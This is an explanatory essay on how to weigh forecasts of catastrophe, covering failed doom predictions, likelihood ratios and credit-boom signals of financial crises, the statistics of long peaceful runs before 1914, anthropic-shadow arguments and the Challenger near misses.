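### Famine and nuclear terrorism

Babson's early warnings of a crash were false alarms about shares, and warnings of larger disasters have failed too. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* recounts how the zoologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* popularised the idea that population growth would lead to mass starvation and collapse within the 1970s. Famines struck Bangladesh, Ethiopia and other places that decade, but food became more plentiful for the world as a whole. Ehrlich's forecast was wrong, which is easy to judge because he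 gave a date and a mechanism.

The forecasts of nuclear terrorism that Ferguson quoted in 2008 are harder to judge. The highest was Richard Garwin's 20 percent a year, which some specialists thought at the time was too high. A writer at the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that Garwin's figure made an attack within twenty years virtually certain. He was worried enough about terrorists to have co-written an article on how they might build a bomb, but he thought the real probability was about ten times lower.

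Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in 2004 that a terrorist nuclear attack was more likely than not by 2014. The forecast assumed, as he repeated in an article for Harvard's Belfer Center, that governments would stay "on autopilot", doing no more and no less than they were doing then. No attack came, but governments did do more, including holding four summits between 2010 and 2016 on securing nuclear material. Allison can therefore say that his condition was not met, and nobody can show whether the extra effort prevented an attack.

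Matthew Bunn's 29 percent was a more modest claim than it looks when quoted. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) modeled how terrorists might get a bomb. One plausible set of inputs, which he offered as an example, gave a 29 percent risk of nuclear terrorism over ten years. He noted that informed observers' estimates ranged from 1 to 50 percent, and he did not think anyone could calculate the risk reliably.

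Ten years without an attack are only weak evidence against Bunn's estimate, which gave that outcome a 71 percent chance. The sceptic's estimate, about a 2 percent chance of an attack each year, gave it 82 percent. It would take more than 160 years without an attack before that record was ten times as probable on the sceptic's estimate as on Bunn's. A single forecast of this kind can hardly ever be proved wrong, whether the forecaster was careful or careless. Telling careful forecasters from careless ones requires collecting many forecasts and checking whether, for example, about 29 in every 100 events given a 29 percent chance happened. That works for recessions and elections, but there are too few possible catastrophes to do the same for them.

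### The argument from failed apocalypses

In an April 2026 essay for Palladium, a magazine about politics and society, the writer Ben Landau-Taylor lists popular fears since 1918: that bombing would end civilisation, that fallout would poison the whole earth, that soot from burning cities would block out the sun, that people would run out of food and metals, that pollution or warming would make the planet uninhabitable, and most recently that AI would kill everyone. Civilisation has survived so far, and he concludes that the demand for such predictions greatly exceeds the supply of disasters.

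Landau-Taylor also describes how he thinks these forecasts spread. Scholars start with something that would be fatal if taken to an extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some then argue, with caveats but on much weaker grounds, that it could happen within ten or twenty years. Journalists, activists and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, and nobody formally admits that the forecast failed. Landau-Taylor thinks the unjustified step is nearly always from "possible" to "soon". He still thinks technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

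His account of how caveats get lost is convincing, and it matches what happened to Bloch, whose title led readers to think he had called war impossible. The count is less convincing, because a warning can be well judged even if the danger never happens. If someone warned of ten independent dangers, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening, on average nine would not happen, and there would be a 35 percent chance that none did. This doesn't excuse forecasters who spoke with certainty, such as Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, who in 1932 described the next war as one in which "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be".

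Whether Baldwin's forecast was right also depends on the standard used to judge it. He expected another great war in which aircraft destroyed cities. It came within seven years, and bombers burned much of London, Dresden and Tokyo. Palladium scores the forecast as a failure because civilisation survived, and notes that the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, a similar share to the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. Baldwin was right about the war and most of how it would be fought, but wrong about its severity. By a standard that includes systemic catastrophes, and not only the end of the world, he was mostly right.

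Nuclear winter should not be on the list, because scientists predicted that soot would cool the earth after a large nuclear war, and there has been no such war. Landau-Taylor gives reasons to doubt the models, such as the fact that smoke from the 1991 Gulf War oil fires did not rise as high as predicted. Those are arguments about the physics. The absence of a nuclear winter so far is not evidence about whether one would follow a war.

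The other problem is survivorship bias. If one of these predictions of human extinction had come true, nobody would have been left to write the essay, so a list drawn up in 2026 was bound to contain only failures, however great the danger had been. This applies only to predictions of extinction. Many people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted, and historians would have recorded them, so the absence of those famines is real evidence against him.

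### Warnings that prevented what they predicted

Landau-Taylor includes replacing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, among the problems that industry solved. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops. Nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards for years until they reach the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom loose. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen, then gives it up to another oxygen atom and is free to start again. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way.

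Manufacturers disputed the theory, but the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists in Antarctica reported that springtime ozone above them had fallen by roughly a third. Molina and Rowland were right about the chemistry, but they had expected slow thinning over the whole world and had not foreseen a hole over the South Pole, where reactions on icy clouds speed up the damage. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs, and in the 1990s they tightened this to a near-total ban. The hole still opens every spring, but it has stopped growing, and scientists expect it to close around the 2060s. In a NASA simulation of a world without the treaty, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

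No catastrophe followed either the ozone warning or Babson's 1926 crash warning, but only the ozone warning is supported by evidence that does not depend on the forecast. Scientists measured the hole as it formed, governments removed the cause that Molina and Rowland had named, and the damage then stopped getting worse. The NASA figure comes from a model, but the measurements are enough to show that the danger was real.

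Ehrlich's famine prediction fails that test. Plant breeders had been developing high-yielding wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting it when his book appeared, so the book can't have caused the harvests that proved it wrong. Some of Landau-Taylor's other examples look more like the ozone layer. He says that scrubbers and better landfills solved most of the pollution problem, and that most wealthy countries made them compulsory during the 1970s, when public alarm about pollution was high. That alarm very likely contributed to the laws.

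Wars are harder to sort, since nothing measures how close one came to breaking out. Chadefaux suggests that predicting a war may make it less likely, because governments that see it coming try to avoid it. In 1912 and 1913, ambassadors settled the dispute over Serbia's port amid loud public warnings of a European war. If warnings sometimes help prevent wars, part of the surprise he found at the outbreak of wars comes from selection, because some of the wars that people saw coming never happened and so do not appear in his data.

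## Is widespread optimism evidence of safety?

If economists, investors and officials nearly all expect things to go well, the danger may seem smaller than the base rate of disasters suggests. Whether it is smaller depends on how often people are just as optimistic when a disaster is coming.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if a catastrophe is coming, divided by how probable it is if none is coming. A ratio above 1 should raise our estimate of the danger, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged.

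To use the ratio, we express the chance of a catastrophe as odds. A 7 percent chance is odds of 7 to 93. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what we believed before the observation, and the posterior odds are what we should believe after it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 7 percent chance of a financial crisis in the next three years, and that optimism prevails before 90 percent of crises and in 80 percent of ordinary times. Among 1,000 such countries, about 70 will have a crisis, and 63 of those are optimistic. Of the other 930, 744 are optimistic. So 63 of the 807 optimistic countries will have a crisis, which is 7.8 percent, slightly more than the 7 percent for all countries.

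If optimism prevails before only 60 percent of crises, because some people notice the trouble, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the chance of a crisis to 5.3 percent, so optimism is only slightly reassuring. For the chance to fall to 1 percent, optimism would have to precede only about one in nine crises.

The years before 1914, 1929 and 2008 can help us estimate only how common optimism is before a disaster. Whether optimism is evidence of safety also depends on how common it is in ordinary times, when people are probably nearly as optimistic.

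Economists' forecasts are one kind of optimism that we can compare before recessions and before other years. According to An and colleagues, economists forecasting in April of the previous year expected growth in 97 percent of recession years and 99 percent of other years. A forecast of growth was 0.97 times as common before recession years as before other years, while a forecast of a fall in output, though much rarer, was 4.7 times as common.

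### When optimism is informative

The same forecasters were much more useful a year later. In April of the year being forecast, they still expected growth in 45 percent of recession years, compared with 98 percent of other years. A forecast of growth now had a likelihood ratio of 0.46, so it cut the odds of a recession by more than half. The economists could see how the year had begun, and many in countries heading for a recession had changed their minds.

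Optimism is reassuring when people have looked at something that would worry them if there were a problem, and more so when they looked separately. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a bank analyst approves 90 percent of sound banks and 45 percent of unsound ones. An unsound bank is then half as likely to be approved as a sound one, so one approval cuts a 7 percent chance that the bank is unsound to 3.6 percent. If ten analysts examine the bank separately and all approve, the chance falls to about 0.007 percent. If one analyst examines the bank and the other nine copy him, it stays at 3.6 percent.

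People can make the same mistake without copying one another. In 2005, ten analysts could each have estimated the risk of a national fall in house prices from the same record since 1972, which contained no such fall. Their agreement would have been little better evidence than one analyst's opinion.

An analyst who would lose his job for objecting may approve nearly every bank, sound or not, in which case his approval is almost no evidence that a bank is sound. IMF staff described something like this before 2008. We should expect better information from people who would profit from finding trouble, but they can mislead us too, since the price of insurance on subprime securities stayed flat through 2006.

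### Credit booms

Some features of a boom are much better evidence of how safe it is than the mood. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) covers 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. It counts a crisis when banks failed widely and bank shares fell by more than 30 percent, or when there was a banking panic.

They counted a country as being in a business boom if, over three years, its companies' debts had grown by more than about 9 percent of national output and share prices had risen by more than about 30 percent after inflation. These thresholds mark the top fifth of cases for debt growth and the top third for price growth. They defined household booms in the same way, using household debt and house prices.

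A crisis began within three years after 45 percent of business boom years and 37 percent of household boom years, when debt and prices were both growing fast. After normal years, when neither was growing fast, the figure was about 7 percent. Fast growth in debt alone or in prices alone was a much weaker signal. Price growth counted as fast if it was in the top third.

| | Debt growth in the lowest fifth | Debt growth in the middle fifth | Debt growth in the highest fifth |
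|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices and business debt | 11.5 percent | 11.1 percent | 45.3 percent |
| House prices and household debt | 2.7 percent | 1.4 percent | 36.8 percent |

Across all years, the chance of a crisis was about 12 percent. A boom in share prices without rapid borrowing was no more dangerous than an average year, and a boom in house prices without rapid borrowing looks safer than average. The two low figures for houses are shaky, since each rests on only one country-year that preceded a crisis. Most people notice rising prices in a boom, but these were dangerous mainly when borrowing was also growing rapidly.

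We can also compute likelihood ratios from the study's counts. In the next table, the top row repeats the recession forecasts for comparison, and the last four rows are the strong booms described above. A mild boom requires only that debt growth be in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds.

| Observation | Share of crises it preceded | Share of other years it preceded | Likelihood ratio |
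|---|---|---|---|
| Economists forecast growth (recessions) | 97 percent | 99 percent | 0.97 |
| Mild boom, business or household | 82 percent | 59 percent | 1.4 |
| Strong boom, business or household | 64 percent | 21 percent | 3.0 |
| Strong household boom | 48 percent | 16 percent | 3.1 |
| Strong business boom | 40 percent | 11 percent | 3.7 |
| Strong booms in both | 16 percent | 3 percent | 5.5 |

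A strong boom in either sector roughly triples the odds of a crisis, whereas the optimism in the illustrative example changed them by a quarter at most. The effect of a mild boom falls in between, because mild booms preceded most crises but also most years without one. The same is probably true of widespread optimism.

The ratios for strong booms are, if anything, too low for someone looking three years ahead. For example, Denmark was in a business boom from 2005 to 2007 and had a crisis in 2008, but this method counts 2006 and 2007 as ordinary years that followed a boom. If we instead look for a crisis in the three years after each year of business boom, the ratio is about 6.

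### How far to trust the prediction

Greenwood and colleagues' signal missed 18 of the 50 crises in their sample, because those crises came without a strong boom in the previous three years. It also gave false alarms in 109 of the 170 years of strong boom, when no crisis followed within three years. The recession forecasters An and colleagues studied gave far fewer false alarms, but a year ahead they missed nearly every recession.

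Hindsight is a more serious worry, because anyone who designs a crisis signal after 2008 knows to look at debt and house prices. Greenwood and colleagues therefore repeated the test with data that ended in 2000. The result hardly changed for business booms and became stronger for household booms. When they also lowered the thresholds to match the smaller booms of those years, the results were somewhat weaker. They also point out that economists were suspicious of credit booms long before 2008. Household booms did not help predict crises in developing countries, but that sample had only 106 country-years.

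The United States was in a household boom from 2002 to 2006. When Greenwood and colleagues also took account of how many other countries were booming, they estimated the American chance of a crisis within three years at 31 percent in 2002 and 51 percent in 2006. Germany was not close to a boom in 2007, but its estimated chance was 37 percent because about a third of the other countries were in one. Greenwood and colleagues fitted their equation partly to the 2008 crisis, so nobody could have produced exactly these numbers at the time.

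Even if the chance of a crisis is 51 percent, a regulator still has to decide whether to act. At 45 percent, acting is worthwhile as long as an unnecessary intervention costs less than about four-fifths of what a necessary one would save. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that never acting would make sense only if false alarms were extremely expensive. They found that growth was close to normal after booms that did not end in a crisis, but this does not measure what stopping those booms would have cost. They acknowledge that rigorous estimates of those costs are lacking.

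### Did bank shareholders see it coming?

Investors may know that credit booms are dangerous and take the risk anyway because they expect a good return. *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (Baron and Xiong, 2017) tested this with bank shares in 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. Bank shareholders have good reason to watch for the danger because they often lose heavily in a crisis.

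Bank shares had, on average, a 19.3 percent chance of crashing at some point in the next three years, where a crash means a fall of 30 percent or more in a single quarter. That chance rose by 5.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of growth in bank lending, a large but not unusual increase in lending. If shareholders had recognised this, they would have paid less for the shares and earned more on average, to make up for the occasional crash.

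For each standard deviation of growth in bank lending, bank shareholders' returns over the next three years were about 11 percentage points lower. After the biggest lending booms, in the top 5 percent of a country's own history, shareholders ended up on average about 31 percent behind someone who had kept the money in safe short-term loans (a log excess return of minus 37 percent). Investors with a strong taste for risk might accept a return barely above the safe rate, but they would have no reason to accept one far below it. Baron and Xiong conclude that shareholders were too optimistic or had neglected the risk of a crash, although figures on bank lending were public.

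The negative returns also appear between 1950 and 2003, a period that includes neither the Depression nor the 2008 crisis. But they come from only 19 separate episodes, and lending growth explains about 13 percent of the variation in three-year returns, so it would have been a poor guide for timing the market.

Baron and Xiong also compared lending growth with the dividend yield, which they used to measure investors' mood. The yield is a company's yearly dividend divided by its share price, so it falls when enthusiastic investors pay more for each dollar of dividends. Low yields were followed by poor average returns on bank shares but, unlike lending growth, did not reliably predict crashes. Returns after a lending boom were worst when yields were low. Investors' mood is therefore useful for judging a boom if we already know that banks have been lending heavily, but on its own it is a poor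 guide to a crash.

Lenders were also calm before crises. *Is Risk Mispriced* (2023) reports Krishnamurthy and Muir's finding that the extra yield on risky debt was about 25 percent below average in the years before a crisis, and that low extra yields helped to predict crises. Lenders' confidence has therefore been a mild warning in credit markets.

### Quiet markets

Low volatility, meaning unusually small swings in share prices, may also be a warning. In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) compared monthly share prices for 60 countries, going back as far as 1800, with a list of 259 banking crises. For each country and year, they estimated the normal level of volatility from past data only, then measured how far actual volatility was above or below it.

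Long spells of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not once other factors, such as inflation and public debt, were taken into account. When volatility had averaged one percentage point below normal over five years, the chance that a crisis would begin was about one percentage point higher. The effect was smaller for shorter spells and also for spells of ten years, perhaps because by then people had come to see the calm as normal.

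If we pick one year in which a crisis began and one in which none did, low volatility correctly identifies the crisis year about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a smaller set of countries, low volatility and credit growth together were right 85 percent of the time.

The link between low volatility and crises is less general than a 211-year sample suggests. Danielsson and colleagues found no significant link between 1800 and 1913, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. They also found none in 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006, using either the standard list of crises or an alternative one. They attribute the standard list's result to the small number of crises in those countries and years. That is reasonable, but it means that the link they found overall depends on pooling many countries over a long period. A few quiet years in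 one country are therefore only a weak warning for its regulator.

### How calm can create danger

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that calm helps to cause the danger that grows alongside it. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) divides borrowers into three types according to how they can pay their debts. Suppose a landlord earns $60,000 a year from a building, and interest rates are 5 percent.

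| Loan | Yearly interest | Minsky's name | How the landlord pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $20,000 | Hedge finance | The rent covers the interest and gradually repays the loan. |
| $1,000,000 | $50,000 | Speculative finance | The rent covers the interest, but the landlord needs a new loan when this one falls due. |
| $1,500,000 | $75,000 | Ponzi finance | The rent does not cover the interest, so the landlord has to borrow more or sell something. |

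If interest rates rise to 7 percent, the million-dollar loan costs $70,000 a year in interest, and a speculative borrower becomes a Ponzi borrower without borrowing any more. Landlords in this position all have to sell at about the same time, which pushes prices down and ruins others.

Minsky held that an economy made up mostly of hedge borrowers tends to be stable, but that over a long period of prosperity it drifts towards speculative and Ponzi finance. His 1992 paper explains this only briefly. Bankers make money by lending and keep inventing new kinds of loan. Firms can repay their debts only if they make profits, and in his simplest model total profits equal total investment, so each firm's loans turn out well as long as other firms keep borrowing to invest. The good repayment records that lenders see during a boom are therefore partly a result of the boom. Similarly, rising house prices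 let American mortgage borrowers who were in trouble sell or refinance.

Minsky did not test his idea statistically in that paper, but Danielsson and colleagues found part of the pattern he described. After long spells of low volatility, lending rose above its trend, and financial firms borrowed more against each dollar of their own capital. These findings do not show whether borrowers' incomes still covered their debts, which is the change that matters most in Minsky's account. He also thought that a collapse like that of 1929 to 1933 had become much less likely because governments now stepped in to support banks and profits.

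*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2010) explains how markets can become fragile even if nobody borrows too much. In its model, investors want safe securities and ignore certain unlikely risks, so banks create securities that look safe but would lose money if one of those risks came true.

Suppose a bank holds mortgages worth $100 million. If investors believe that losses can never exceed 10 percent, the bank can sell them $90 million of securities that seem perfectly safe. But if losses could reach 30 percent, only $70 million of those securities are safe, and the bank could sell the other $20 million only because investors overlooked the danger. Once investors notice it, they all want to exchange these securities for traditional safe ones, such as government bonds, and the market collapses because the bank sold too many.

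In this account, optimism adds to the danger, because the more completely people ignore a risk, the more exposed to it they become. The theory fits the AAA layers of mortgage products that failed in 2007 and 2008. It fits the banks' own analysts less well, since those at Lehman Brothers considered a meltdown and gave it a 5 percent chance. The negative returns Baron and Xiong found are stronger evidence of neglect, because they show that investors overpaid for bank shares in many countries and decades.

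### Wars and new technologies

All these measurements come from finance and may not apply to other kinds of catastrophe. The dangerous part of a boom was rapid borrowing, which statisticians can measure, but no equivalent figure exists for the risk of a great war. Financial crises also number in the hundreds, while wars among the great powers have been too few to calculate a likelihood ratio.

The limited evidence on wars points partly the other way. In Chadefaux's index, newspapers reported more tension in the year before wars, so a quiet press was mildly reassuring. But Afflerbach argues that statesmen took greater risks in 1914 because they trusted in peace, which resembles Minsky's argument. This is one historian's interpretation of one case, and others reject it. Diplomatic calm might encourage recklessness or reflect real efforts to settle disputes, and we would need to know which before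 treating it as a warning.

Even in finance, the results depend on time and place. Low volatility did not help predict banking crises before 1914, and household debt did not help predict them in developing countries. A pattern that fails in some banking systems may not hold for war or AI.

The rule for updating odds applies everywhere, but the numbers don't carry over from one risk to another. If companies borrow heavily to build a new technology, their debts are evidence about the chance of a financial crisis, but not about whether the technology itself could cause a disaster. Confidence that the technology is safe is evidence only if it comes from people who have examined the technology themselves and would speak up if they found a problem.

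## How much does a run of good years prove?

By June 1914 Europe's great powers had gone 43 years without fighting one another, since the war of 1870–71 between France and Prussia. Unlike widespread confidence, that record was something anyone could check without trusting an expert. Its value as evidence depends on how likely 43 years without such a war would have been even in a dangerous Europe.

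### The arithmetic of quiet years

If the chance of a great-power war is p every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of n years without a war is (1 − p)^n.

| Risk of war each year | Chance of 43 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 96 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 81 percent |
| 1 percent | 65 percent |
| 3 percent | 27 percent |
| 5 percent | 11 percent |
| 10 percent | 1 percent |

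A quiet run this long is three times as probable with an annual war risk of 0.5 percent as with one of 3 percent, so it should triple the odds in favour of the lower figure. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should now put 75 percent on the lower one, and their estimate of the chance of war in the next ten years would fall from about 16 percent to about 10 percent. This is weak evidence, since it would take about 90 quiet years to shift the odds tenfold. The record is much stronger evidence against a risk of 10 percent a year, but it barely helps anyone choose between 0.1 and 0.5 percent.

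The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from its past record. If something has happened k times in n tries, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (k + 1) / (n + 2). After 43 years without a war, the rule gives a 1/45 chance of war in the next year, or about 2 percent.

Laplace's rule assumes that, before looking at the record, we thought every yearly risk from 0 to 100 percent equally plausible, which nobody thinks about war. Another standard assumption, which puts more weight on the extremes, halves the estimate to about 1 percent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting advice when an event has never happened, and they recommend using what we already know.

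Europeans in 1914 knew that great powers had fought each other in the Crimean War, in Italy in 1859, in Germany in 1866 and in France in 1870. Counting from 1871 leaves out all four wars, and Laplace's rule then puts the risk of another at about 2 percent a year. Counting from Waterloo in 1815 gives four wars in 99 years and a risk of about 5 percent a year. Which estimate is better depends on whether Europe had changed since 1871, which we can't determine by counting years.

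A run of quiet years also puts an upper bound on the yearly risk. If the risk were 1 − 0.05^(1/n) a year, n quiet years in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time, so statisticians use that value as a 95 percent upper bound. For 43 years the bound is 6.7 percent, and the shortcut 3/n gives 7 percent. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons. A surgeon whose first 30 patients all survive a new operation can rule out only a death rate above about 10 percent.

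The upper bound is a poor estimate of the risk. Winkler and colleagues warn that using it as one, out of caution, can lead to errors in later calculations. At 7 percent a year, the chance of war within ten years is about a half. The 43 quiet years are too few to rule that figure out, but they are not evidence for it.

### When one year differs from the next

The rule of three requires independent events and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. It also requires a record that would include a disaster as reliably as a quiet year.

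The risk of war may not have been constant. If it was 0.5 percent a year until 1904 and 5 percent a year for the last ten years, the chance of 43 quiet years was 51 percent, compared with 81 percent if it had stayed at 0.5 percent. The record therefore favours a constant low risk by only 1.6 to 1. If the risk had jumped to 5 percent only in the last three years, the ratio would be 1.15 to 1. A long quiet record is nearly worthless as evidence about a recent change, and Europe did change after 1911, with larger armies and governments that were less willing to back down.

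The years were not independent either. All four great-power wars of the century before 1914 began within 17 years of each other, after 39 quiet years and before 43 more. If four wars had fallen at random over those 99 years, the chance of such a tight cluster would be about 2 percent. That figure slightly overstates the evidence for clustering, because the calculation was done after the cluster was noticed. Prussia's victory over Austria in 1866 alarmed the French and helped cause their war with Prussia four years later.

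Quiet years can also depend on one another. If the peace after 1871 rested on a few diplomatic arrangements that each lasted a decade or more, its 43 years count as only three or four trials. After three successes, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance that the next arrangement fails is 63 percent.

### Rare and very large disasters

In 1857 the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that wars had long "been becoming less frequent". He cited as proof Britain's nearly forty years of peace before the Crimean War. Three more wars between great powers began in the next thirteen years. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of research on prediction, quotes this passage and adds that the relative peace since 1945 means nothing statistically because large wars are so far apart.

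The computer scientist Aaron Clauset found that the peace since 1945 proves something, but less than most people suppose. His analysis, published in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and explained again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and the number of soldiers killed in battle in each.

Clauset started from two claims by Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist who studied wars in the first half of the twentieth century. Richardson claimed that new wars arrive at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law, meaning most are small and a very few are enormous. In Clauset's illustration, if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.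 Someone measuring Americans one at a time would believe for a long time that everybody was tiny.

Both claims fitted the data. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the sizes of the larger wars matched a power law. Clauset then counted a war as "large" if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
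| 1914–1939 alone | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars were half as frequent after 1940 as before. To see whether luck could explain this, Clauset simulated history many times, keeping the years in which the 95 wars in his data began but giving each war a size drawn at random from the real list. In 62 percent of the simulated histories, at least 64 years passed with five or fewer large wars, although the risk had not changed. In 11 percent, ten or more large wars began within 27 years, as in the era of the world wars.

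He also ran the simulation forward and found that, if large wars kept coming at the postwar rate, it would take about another 100 years for the pattern to become too unusual to put down to chance. Even with no large war anywhere after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since become a large war by his definition. If the risk has not changed, the chance of a war that kills at least as many soldiers as the Second World War did is 43 percent in any century.

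The 62 percent is weaker evidence against the optimists than it looks. It counts a peaceful stretch anywhere in 181 years, whereas people who credit nuclear weapons for the long peace named a starting date and had a reason for it. Clauset also compared the wars before and after 1945 directly, and said in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that he saw no evidence of change in either their sizes or their rate. But with so few large wars, this comparison could easily miss a moderate improvement. Clauset accepts this and concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. He also thinks other research shows that democracy, alliances and trade reduce the risk of war.

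Clauset's model cannot have held for all of history. It implies a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths. No such war has happened, so he concludes that the rules of conflict must have changed before the last 200 years. They could change again, for better or worse, and it might take a century of war data to detect the change.

### Disasters that leave no one to count them

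Human extinction is a special case because nobody can look back on it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this biases the historical record. The paper considers a supervolcano that has a 50 percent chance of erupting in a given period, and assumes humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption.

If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50 percent chance of a volcanic eruption, and nine in ten eruptions killed everyone, we would expect 500 eruptions, with people surviving on 50 of those planets. Of the 550 planets that still had people, only 50, or 9 percent, would have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50 percent. If every eruption killed everyone, no survivors would find an eruption in their planet's past, however likely eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on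 the historical record when the event would certainly wipe us out.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that they have left out the fact that we survived at all, which is itself evidence. Suppose there are also 1,000 safer planets, where the chance of an eruption is only 10 percent. The volcano stays quiet on 900 of these and erupts on 100, of which 10 remain inhabited. Someone who finds no past eruption, and doesn't know which kind of planet they live on, could be on any of the 900 quiet safer planets or the 500 quiet dangerous ones, so the odds are 1.8 to 1 that they live on a safer one.

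An observer on Mars, in no danger from the volcano, would reach the same odds, 1.8 to 1, by dividing the 90 percent chance of no eruption on a safer planet by the 50 percent chance on a dangerous one. The shadow seems to matter only if we look at survivors alone. Among inhabited planets, 99 percent of the safer ones and 91 percent of the dangerous ones have had no eruption, a ratio of just 1.09. But the safer planets are also 1.65 times as likely to have inhabitants, and multiplying the two ratios gives 1.8.

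*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses an example with two guns to argue that survival is evidence of lower risk. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. The player probably has the safer gun and should keep it for a second round. A player who keeps the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

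According to the post, the shadow can still return if we assume that there are a vast number of inhabited planets and that we should regard ourselves as a random draw from observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Some such observers would then exist however high the risk, so our being among them would tell us little about it. The post describes the second assumption as arbitrary, and it is hard to see what would justify it. Thomas's reply seems right, at least for risks that have stayed the same.

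On that basis, humanity's record is quite strong. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from 200,000 years of human survival that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. They also checked for anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because only surviving species can study their own past. If extinction were common, most species that survived long enough to do science would have developed it quickly, so their scientists would find a short history. In their simplest model, allowing for this bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two.

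Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that no similar guarantee covers dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war. The formula that gave an upper bound of 6.7 percent for the peace before 1914 gives an upper bound of 3.7 percent on the annual risk of extinction after eighty years with nuclear weapons.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the O-rings, rubber seals in a joint of one of the solid-fuel booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*.

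Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Solid-fuel rockets of all kinds had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, and he thought special care might bring the failure rate of the best ones a little below 1 in 100.

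All 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident returned safely. That record was almost certain if the managers' estimate of the risk was right and 79 percent likely if the engineers' estimate was, so it favoured the managers' estimate by less than 1.3 to 1. With the accident included, the evidence favoured the engineers' estimate by about 800 to 1. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

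On several of those 24 flights, hot gas had eaten into the O-rings, which the designers had never intended. On one flight the damage reached a third of the ring's radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when the cut was as deep as the full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge would have no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

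NASA did not understand why the erosion varied so much from flight to flight, so it could not know that the next case would be as mild. Feynman compared its reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next". As in the example of the two guns, a player learns something from surviving only if they don't already know how dangerous the gun is. The eroded rings should have alerted NASA to the danger, just as seeing the bullet go in alerts the player.

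Officials also changed what counted as a failure. The Federal Aviation Administration, America's aviation regulator, counts a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. When NASA found cracks in the blades of the shuttle's main engines, it decided to count only a complete fracture, and Feynman noted that no engine had failed under this new definition.

Experiments suggest that NASA's managers were reacting as most people do. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both far above the one who failed. In a second set of experiments, all participants read the same data on failures, and those who also read about earlier near misses chose riskier options.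 They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

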